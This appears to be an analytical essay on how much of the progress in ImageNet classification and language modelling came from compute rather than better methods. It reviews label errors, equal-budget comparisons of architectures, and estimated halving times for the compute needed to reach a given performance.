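Erdil and Besiroglu put compute's share at 30% to 55%, but that range reflects only differences between pairs of models and leaves out the uncertainty in the halving time, which matters more. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, compute grew 8,500-fold while methods improved for eight years. Compute's share of the resulting growth in effective compute is 55% with a halving time of 8.95 months and 68% with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. At the two ends of the 95% interval for the halving time, it is 33% and 78%. About half is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence does not rule out a third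 or three-quarters.

### ImageNet as a yardstick today

The top accuracy on ImageNet has barely risen since the study appeared. In mid-2026, the highest top-1 accuracy on the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything*, a page by an independent tracker, was still the 91.0% that Google's CoCa reached in May 2022, though such lists can miss results. Scores had begun to cluster even earlier. On OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet*, an archived leaderboard, several models from between late 2019 and spring 2022 are within about a tenth of a point of one another, near 88.4%.

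Faulty labels are a large part of the reason. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 test images with suggestions from AI models. The annotators judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one of ImageNet's categories, so a network can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture. Another 3.8% show nothing from any category.

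Leaving out that last group, the original label is wrong on 4,150 of 48,114 images, or 8.6%, so a perfect classifier would match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a vision transformer from 2023, matches them 91.3% of the time, even though it is right on only about 97% of the images whose original labels were correct. To reach 91.3%, it must have given the original, wrong label on roughly a third or more of the mislabelled images. Presumably it learned to do so from training images with similar errors. Higher scores near the top of the ranking may therefore partly reflect better imitation of ImageNet's mistakes.

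The new labels also affect some kinds of model more than others. Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but raised EVA-02's by only 0.05 points. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) shows that the scores of such general-purpose models also depend heavily on how researchers pose the question and interpret the reply. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already scored above 95% on earlier sets of corrected labels, and they call top-1 accuracy "an insufficient measure of further progress".

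Researchers can still measure gains if they restrict the training data. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network. But these gains are about half a point, and the test has thousands of doubtful labels.

Harder versions of ImageNet also contain wrong labels, often in a higher proportion, because selecting images that good models fail on also selects images with bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that between 36% and 58% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. When the scoring also accepted corrected labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

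A search turned up no study since 2022 that repeats the decomposition for vision, and more recent work still relies on the old estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold saving, *GATE* uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes their estimate of nine months. Refitting the same formula with models from the past four years added would probably not help much, because many of them score close to 90%, where the differences between models are smaller than the error in the labels.

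## Do vision architectures still differ when recipe and budget are equal?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods contributed about as much as compute to progress on ImageNet. Their formula uses a single yearly rate of improvement for methods, so it cannot separate architecture from training recipe. Researchers can separate the two by training one network with several recipes, or several networks on the same budget.

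### New recipes for old networks

The smallest experiment of this kind is from 2022, when Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 digit reader by Yann LeCun and colleagues. The original was a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters that learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His version made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

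He then modernised the recipe step by step. A new loss function let the network fit its training images perfectly, but test mistakes rose to 87. A newer optimiser reduced them to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel cut them to 43. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them, cut them to 32. In all, mistakes fell by about 60% with a network of the same size.

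Erdil and Besiroglu describe this gain as needing no additional compute, which is true only of running the finished network. Karpathy went from 23 passes through the training images to 80, so training took about 3.5 times as many operations. He found that longer training with the old recipe hardly helped, so the extra passes alone would have achieved little. More data did help. With 50,000 training images, the old recipe made 54 mistakes and the modern one 24.

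Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did badly at this scale. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such designs to an algorithm with a large fixed overhead whose running time grows slowly with problem size, so a cruder algorithm is faster only on small problems. Results from a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters are therefore poor evidence of which design is better today.

Larger experiments have used ResNet-50, a common baseline for new designs. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept its design and looked for a better training recipe. The standard version in the PyTorch library scores 76.1% on ImageNet. The same network scored 80.4% with a different optimiser and loss function, much stronger augmentation, and 600 passes through the training images instead of 90.

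Some of that gain came from compute. Wightman and colleagues' shortest recipe makes 100 passes over smaller images, which takes roughly 40% fewer operations than the standard recipe, and still reaches 78.1%. So 2.0 of the 4.3 points came with less compute. The other 2.3 came with a recipe that takes nearly seven times as many operations as the standard one.

Wightman and colleagues also trained other networks with the 600-pass recipe, without adjusting it. The six networks below need similar numbers of operations per image. SE-ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and ResNet-50-D are modified versions of ResNet-50, ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and EfficientNet-B4 came from an architecture search.

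| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy with the new recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.3 | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50-D | 4.4 | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| ViT-S | 4.6 | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

The gap between the best and worst network shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.6. That exaggerates the effect, because the recipe was designed for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 does better with its own. If each network is judged by its better result, EfficientNet-B4 leads ResNet-50 by 2.5 points. The differences among the other five are hard to distinguish from chance. When Wightman and colleagues ran their 300-pass recipe 100 times on ResNet-50, changing only the random choices made in training, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%.

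In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison with ResNet-200, a deeper network. Better training methods raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. But they added the design changes last, and their results show that the order affects how much each change appears to contribute. Increasing the number of training passes from 90 to 350 lowered accuracy by half a point until they also added regularisation. Dropout lowered it by 0.3 points until they weakened weight decay, another form of regularisation. One of the two design changes, the module that turns ResNet-50 into SE-ResNet-50, added 0.7 points here, but with Wightman and colleagues' recipe ResNet-50 did slightly better without it.

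Comparing networks under the same recipe can still be unfair, because the recipe may suit one network better than another. Wightman and colleagues showed this by tuning one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 scored 79.9% to DeiT-S's 79.6% with the first recipe, but 79.2% to 80.4% with the second. When each network uses its own recipe, the transformer leads by half a point on the usual test images and by 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images.

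Uneven comparisons have produced apparent progress elsewhere in computer vision. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and verifying faces. Papers in this field had claimed large advances over four years, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of the comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper tested its new method on ResNet-50 while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 found a correct match for 48.7% of the images on one benchmark, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for another paper contained an unreported setting that raised accuracy by two points. Most papers also used the test images to choose their settings.

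Musgrave and colleagues retested the methods with the same network, augmentation and optimiser, and tuned each method without using the test images. Most performed about equally well, and the real improvement over the years was "marginal at best". The methods were mostly new loss functions, so the result does not show that architecture is unimportant. In the ResNet-50 example, a better network probably produced much of the gain that the paper credited to its method.

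### Convolution and attention

The vision transformer is a harder case because it removed much of the inductive bias, or built-in assumptions, that had made convolutional networks suitable for images. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts each image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and feeds them to a transformer as if they were words. At that size, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14, or 196, patches. Attention connects every patch to every other from the first layer, and the network starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours.

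The Vision Transformer learned the spatial layout of images during training. It has a set of adjustable numbers for each position in the image, and these became most alike for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Some of the attention in the early layers also covered only short distances. This was less common when Dosovitskiy and colleagues put convolutional layers before the transformer, which suggests that short-range attention served the same function as convolution.

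A vision transformer needs many images to learn these things. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and ResNets on parts of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images. A transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that took slightly more computation to run when both were trained on 9 million images, but did better with 90 million or more.

A large vision transformer trained on the full collection reached 87.8% on ImageNet, slightly more than the convolutional network BiT-L, with about a fifteenth of the training time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that differences in optimiser and schedule could explain part of this. When they compared 18 models under more equal conditions, the transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as ResNets for the same performance. Hybrids of the two designs were slightly better than pure transformers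 at small budgets, but that advantage disappeared in larger models.

The training recipe also partly explained the vision transformer's handicap on small datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model reached about 78% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone. A vision transformer of the same size reached 81.8% with a later recipe that used stronger augmentation. Augmentation may help a network learn some of what is built into convolution, since a network trained on shifted copies of a picture can learn that the shift doesn't matter.

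Brooks had estimated that learning what convolution provides would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The vision transformer needed far more images than a ResNet, but with enough of them it needed less compute. This is strong evidence against his estimate, but the test is incomplete because the vision transformer still applies the same parameters to every patch, which is part of what convolution builds in.

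### Giving convolution the same advantages

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' comparison used ResNets, a design that was already five years old. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how well a convolutional network would do if it borrowed the transformer's other features but not attention. They compared their final network, ConvNeXt-T, with Swin-T, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows. Both take about 4.5 billion operations per image and were trained for 300 passes on ImageNet.

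| Version of the network | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 with its old recipe | 76.1% |
| With a transformer-style recipe | 78.8% |
| With layers redistributed between stages | 79.4% |
| With the image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5% |
| With filters that treat each channel separately, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| With blocks that widen in the middle, and 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
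| With fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| With fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
| With separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3% |

On these figures, the recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points and the design for 3.2. But Wightman and colleagues trained an unchanged ResNet-50 to 79.8% in the same number of passes. Measured against that result, the new design adds only 2.2 points. Attention contributed nothing to ConvNeXt. The design gains came from smaller ideas, all of which researchers had already studied separately in convolutional networks.

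Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt that, like the original vision transformer, keep the same resolution throughout. At three sizes, these scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, while vision transformers of matching size scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. After training on about 14 million images, a large ConvNeXt reached 87.5%, compared with 87.3% for the matching Swin model. Liu and colleagues developed ConvNeXt using the same ImageNet test they reported, which could have favoured it slightly, but it also matched or beat Swin at locating objects in images.

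Fourteen million images is still far fewer than in the collections on which vision transformers did best. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images. They changed only simple settings, such as the learning rate. To compare the models by training time, they estimated how long earlier vision transformers would take on the same chips, Google's TPU-v4.

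| Network | Design | Top-1 accuracy | Core-hours on TPU-v4 | Core-hours on TPU-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

(The paper gives 250 hours for NFNet on TPU-v3, evidently a misprint for 250,000.)

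Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that vision transformers beat convolutional networks in a fair test, and that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson". The result is persuasive about which design to use for image classification, but ImageNet's faulty labels blur differences near 90% accuracy, so networks with different abilities could get similar scores. The transformers also learned from a slightly smaller collection of about 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues found that NFNet's error on held-out JFT images falls predictably as compute grows, but they did not measure the same curve for transformers, so the two designs could still have different scaling exponents.

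Some differences remain between good designs. *CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution with attention, and one of its models nearly matched the best NFNet trained on JFT-300M while using half the training time. This twofold reduction is useful but small compared with the 8,500-fold growth in training compute between AlexNet and ViT-H/14.

These comparisons show that several modern designs work about equally well, but they offer little evidence of how much architecture has contributed to progress since 2012, because they include no older networks. Smith and colleagues limit their claim to "sensibly designed" models, by which they mean networks that are expressive enough and in which the training signal passes reliably through all the layers. Architectural inventions such as residual connections helped make very deep networks trainable in this way.

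### Newer designs

Recent comparisons also include state-space networks, such as those based on Mamba. These process the patches in order while updating a fixed-size running summary, so their computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. The computation for full attention grows with the square of that number, so doubling an image's width and height quadruples the patches and multiplies the computation by sixteen.

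*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares four designs as the image-reading part of the same vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The designs are a plain vision transformer, MaxViT (which mixes convolution with attention), MambaVision (which mixes Mamba with attention) and VMamba (a state-space network). All four had been trained on ImageNet, and each passed 196 pieces of visual information to the rest of the model. VMamba gave the best overall results. Among the plain transformers and the MaxViT models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently made the whole system worse.

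This only partly fits the earlier pattern. Designs with similar ImageNet scores can evidently perform differently when used in a larger system, and the one with the higher score may even perform worse. But ImageNet is a small training set by current standards, and a network with less built-in knowledge of images could catch up if trained on more data, as the vision transformer did.

Equal conditions are still hard to arrange. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares its own replacement for full attention, which needs less computation, with other low-compute alternatives. The comparison used about the same number of parameters, the same data and the same larger model as a teacher, and the paper reports that its own design won. But it describes the tuning of the competitors as "best-effort", and given Musgrave and colleagues' findings, the result needs independent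 confirmation. *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (2026) compares transformer and Mamba designs of 21 to 32 million parameters, but one of the Mamba networks has 24 blocks and the transformers have 12, so similar size does not mean similar compute. None of these comparisons comes close to the budgets that Smith and colleagues used.

### Hardware and reuse

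Counting operations leaves out how well a design suits the available chips. In Wightman and colleagues' measurements, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50 need almost the same number of operations per image, yet on the same chip ResNet-50 processes about 2,540 images a second and EfficientNet-B4 about 560. Bello and colleagues found that, on Google's chips, their improved ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy. Rankings by chip time, however, can depend on the chip. In Smith and colleagues' comparison, NFNet needed less time than all three transformers on TPU-v4 but more than two of them on TPU-v3.

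The plain vision transformer was easier to run efficiently than earlier networks that replaced convolution with attention, an advantage that accuracy at equal compute does not measure. Those earlier networks were efficient in theory, but their specialised attention patterns ran poorly on the chips of the time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the standard transformer almost unchanged, so they could use efficient code already written for language models. Smith and colleagues also grant that vision transformers may be more practical when developers want similar components for images and text.

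Such conveniences can affect how much compute developers give a design. By 2023, the strongest vision transformers had trained for more than 500,000 TPU-v3 core-hours, far more than anyone had used on a convolutional network. If transformers got more compute partly because they were easier to scale and reuse, then architecture caused some of the growth in compute. An equal-budget test removes this effect, and a Shapley calculation attributes it to compute.

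## How much of the progress in language modelling came from compute?

Ho and colleagues gave the most detailed answer for text, using the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had developed for images. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers but in 25 cases from their own tests. Their analysis used the 231 models for which they had a perplexity on Penn Treebank or one of two versions of WikiText, a publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training set. These models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans eight orders of magnitude. A little under half are transformers, and most of the others are recurrent networks. The study covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step.

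### The formula

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that the developers of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, published in 2022. They multiplied model size and data by efficiency factors that grow every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

- L is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training set.
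- t is the number of years since a reference date.
- a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods stretch each parameter and each token.
- α and β are the scaling exponents for model size and data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A and B are constants.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. In some, methods improved only the use of parameters or only the use of data. In others, each benchmark had its own exponents, or the exponents changed over time. To compare the versions, they left out one model, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose drops E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and has separate values of A and B for each benchmark. It explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted results. Versions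 with changing exponents did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether better methods save a constant factor of compute or a factor that grows with scale.

### The halving time

The chosen fit has α = 0.068 and β = 0.040. The yearly coefficients αa and βb are 0.004 and 0.036, so a = 0.06 and b = 0.90. A year of better methods is therefore worth 6% more parameters and 2.5 times as much data. Together, these gains raise effective compute by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 resampled datasets and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

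Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that nearly all the progress came from using data better, but neither yearly coefficient is distinguishable from zero on its own. When one is high in a resampled dataset, the other tends to be low, so their total varies less than either does. One of the researchers writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters.

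The total also depends on the choices made in the fit. The last two rows below come from the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024.

| Fit | Median halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best formulas combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Repeated passes through the text counted as extra data, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
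| The same, with unknown cases treated as one pass | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Models other than transformers only | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |
| Conference version, chosen formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference version, all formulas combined | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |

Most of the medians lie between six and nine months. This agreement is reassuring, although the fits use much the same models. The fit without transformers is too noisy to show any progress, since a negative halving time means that methods got worse. The conference paper gives one fit a median of 6.1 months and another a median of 7.5 months in its text, but reverses them in its chart.

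### Two answers about compute's share

Physical compute's 58% share of the growth in effective compute combines a millionfold growth in compute with a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, both from 2014 to 2023. In powers of ten, the sum is:

6.00 / (6.00 + 4.34) = 58%

Both inputs are rough. The figure of 22,000 comes from combining several formulas, and a halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400 over nine years. The millionfold figure assumes that compute doubled roughly every six months, but that gives growth of 260,000-fold over nine years, and a chart in the conference version seems to show 17-million-fold growth. Substituting any one of these figures changes compute's share only slightly, to between 56% and 62%, because the share depends on logarithms. The uncertainty in the halving time matters more. With millionfold growth in compute, the ends of the original 95% interval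 for the halving time give shares of 45% and 73%.

The second calculation divides the fall in perplexity between pairs of well-known models, using Shapley values. Three of the twelve pairs show the range:

| From | To | Larger models | More data | Better methods | Better methods, conference version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% |
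| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Taken together, the estimates for all twelve pairs attribute 60% to 95% of the progress to larger models and more data, and the remaining 5% to 40% to better methods. The conference version calls the individual shares illustrative because they come from a single set of fitted coefficients.

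Scaling accounts for a larger share of the progress in this calculation than in the first, partly because of which models are paired. Only about a year separates the 2018 transformer from GPT-2, so methods had little time to improve, while OpenAI greatly increased the model's size and the amount of text. The fitted exponents also contribute, since a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the model-size term by about 14%, while the same increase in effective data cuts the data term by about 9%. Nearly all the measured progress in methods works through data, so a tenfold gain from methods lowers perplexity less than a tenfold increase in parameters.

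These shares are little help in judging the effect of architecture, because the formula includes a model's size, training data and date but not its design. The calculation attributes 79% of the gain between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer to a larger model and 21% to better methods, though the field's most important change of architecture happened between the two. The year term can credit that change with only two years of average progress. If the newer model did unusually well for its date because it was a transformer, the calculation leaves out that extra gain.

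Methods account for a smaller share of the progress in later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the main reason is that spending on compute accelerated, particularly around 2018. Research may also have slowed down after the transformer. To test this, they fitted separate rates of improvement before and after each of several cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Methods improved faster after every cutoff, though the difference was large only for 2017. That counts against a slowdown, but they acknowledge that the test could easily miss a modest change.

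### What was the transformer worth?

To estimate the effect of the transformer itself, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of transformer models by a fitted constant, which reduced it by 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to match that reduction, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This is about 20% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. The conference version of the paper gives a higher estimate of 9.6 times as much compute.

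The estimate applies to a budget of 10^25 FLOP and hardly changes at 10^22, where it is 6.6. But the formula almost guarantees this, because in it transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Finding out whether transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows would take experiments with both. The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 network at translation with 61 times less compute. Transformers may also have a larger advantage on long passages, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text that each model could use.

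The coefficients of this fit also imply a halving time of less than six months for progress other than the transformer, shorter than the 8.4 months for all progress including it. The halving time should be longer, because the transformer's separate term now accounts for part of the progress. The data are evidently too noisy to separate one invention from the general trend with much confidence. Even a perfect estimate would leave out any growth in compute that the transformer made practical.

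Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from dividing training compute better between model size and text, which requires no change in architecture. Developers following an earlier scaling law had built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. For a range of compute budgets, Ho and colleagues calculated the best loss under the earlier law and the compute needed to match it under the Chinchilla law. That law reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for PaLM, a much larger Google model. In their summary, they equate this gain to 8 to 16 months of progress.

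### The missing 22,000-fold saving

No later model in the data matches an earlier one with 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but say such a case shouldn't be expected. Someone in 2014 would have had to train a model with 22,000 times as much compute as it would take to match it in 2023, and early researchers did not have that much. This reasonably explains the gap in the evidence, but the 22,000 figure is still an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues also say their work gives no compelling reason to think modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

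Smaller savings are easier to observe. Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, three large transformers, and measured how quickly the required compute fell. The halving times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. In the conference version, they instead report two such comparisons, with halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. Both are above the upper end of the 90% interval for that version's chosen formula, but within the wider interval for all formulas.

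A more recent example gives a similar rate. Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 100 means that the cost halved every 13 months. Some of this must come from better use of the chips, which does not reduce the number of operations, so training compute probably halved more slowly.

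The essay also argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Suppose that switching from LSTMs to transformers saves ten times more compute at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If researchers invented no new methods in those seven years and only built bigger transformers, a formula with a year term would still show a tenfold gain from methods, or 39% a year. The author guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018. The author admits having no experience of training language models, and takes most of the numbers from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

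The argument is sound even if the guess is wrong, but "artefact" is too strong a word. In the imagined case, a laboratory with a 2025 budget would need ten times as much extra compute to do without the transformer, so the saving is real, but it would not be evidence of seven years of new inventions. Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation ignores the possibility that some innovations might matter only at large scale and others might stop helping.

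### Better text and easier tests

The formula also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, and Ho and colleagues accept that their halving time covers both. A forecaster can use the combined figure to estimate how quickly the compute requirement falls, but it doesn't measure progress in architecture.

In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training mix of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, without increasing the amount of text, lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress in methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data would look like almost four years of such progress. Training on Wikipedia helps especially on this test because WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect only a few models, such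 as GPT-2, from the period when developers had moved to large web collections but did not yet routinely include Wikipedia.

Changes in how researchers measured perplexity create a similar problem. Splitting words into smaller pieces cut an LSTM's perplexity by about 30% in one experiment, and undoing some odd formatting in WikiText cut another model's by about 10%. Ho and colleagues reply that a 10% improvement every year is too much to explain by yearly changes in testing. That is convincing for the trend as a whole, since each change helps only once, but less so for comparisons over a year or two, which a single change could distort. When they added vocabulary size to the formula, the halving time was 8.0 months, close to the original. The growing length of text that models can take into account may be a bigger factor. By their rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer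 text was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all measured progress in methods.

### Do laboratories differ?

Whitfill criticises the formula's assumption that every laboratory's methods are equally good at a given date. He replaces the data efficiency factor e^(bt) with e^(bt + ε), where ε is how far a laboratory's methods are above or below the trend. If laboratories with a high ε tend to use smaller datasets, the fitted exponent β is too low and the fit overstates progress in methods. If they tend to use larger datasets, β is too high and the fit understates progress. Whitfill does not claim to know which is more common.

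He suggests a ninefold overstatement by comparing an experimental β of 0.37 with the fitted 0.04, but that factor strictly applies only to the data part of the formula. Reducing that part ninefold and keeping the small gain from parameters unchanged would lengthen the halving time from about eight months to nearly four and a half years.

Ho and colleagues noticed the gap between the exponents and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of that range, scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes, so they are hard to distinguish using this data. Omitting the constant E may also contribute to the gap. The Chinchilla exponents describe how fast the reducible part of the loss shrinks, whereas a fit without E describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly. But omitting E would lower the yearly coefficient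 and the exponent in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, would change little. Ho and colleagues tested a version with E and found a halving time of 8.8 months. This is only mildly reassuring, because that fit put E at about zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly.

Whitfill's own equations also suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. In his simplified version, which ignores model size, selection that lowers β also raises the yearly coefficient. If it had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, the true yearly coefficient would be 0.036 − 0.33g, where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, which would mean that methods got worse over the decade. Datasets grew much faster than that, from about a million words in Penn Treebank to some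 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. However, the same equations imply that a much smaller bias could still seriously distort the result, because it affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The ninefold figure is therefore a poor estimate of the error, but the objection behind it is still valid.

Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but it changed the numbers very little, according to the Epoch AI newsletter. The newsletter gives a central estimate of a threefold gain per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. This interval is much wider than the original paper's because of updated data, not the code error. In halving times, it runs from 2 to about 20 months.

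With a millionfold growth in physical compute over nine years, compute would account for 79% of the growth in effective compute at the slow end of this interval and 27% at the fast end. The slow end is plausible, but the fast end is hard to believe because better methods would have to have multiplied effective compute by more than 10^16 in nine years. The interval also still assumes that all laboratories are equally good. If Whitfill's ninefold correction to the data part were right, methods would have added only about 17% a year, and compute's share would be around 90%.

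## Does the transformer's advantage over older language networks grow with compute?

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, using a formula in which the gain hardly changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the LSTMs fell further behind as compute grew. If this trend continues at the much larger amounts of compute that laboratories use, the transformer's gain has kept rising since 2017 because developers trained bigger transformers.

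### How a gain can grow

Suppose that with training compute C, an old network has a reducible loss of a / C^α and a new one has a reducible loss of b / C^β. Let C′ be the compute with which the new network matches the old one:

b / C′^β = a / C^α

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.09, the gain is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, so it grows tenfold with each thousandfold increase in C. That increase cuts the old network's reducible loss by about a third, while the new network needs only a hundredfold increase for the same cut.

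When the exponents differ, the gain also depends on which network has the budget C. The formula above compares an old network trained with C to a new one trained with less. If the new network is trained with C instead, the old one needs (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1) times as much compute to match it. With the same exponents as before, this gain grows as the square root of C, so a thousandfold increase in C makes it 32 times larger.

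### Most changes to the transformer were worth little

Gundlach and colleagues first tested the smaller inventions one at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The gains below are for reaching a loss of 5.3.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers after each block | Rescaling them before each block | 1.87 |
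| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm, an older rescaling formula | RMSNorm, a simpler one | 1.09 |
| One common learning-rate schedule | Another | less than 1.05 |

These figures are specific to the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite other studies in which the gain from rotary encoding ranges from 10% to 70%, and they expect the gain to depend on the length of the text. In 2021 Narang and colleagues had already reported that many published modifications to the transformer did not carry over to other implementations.

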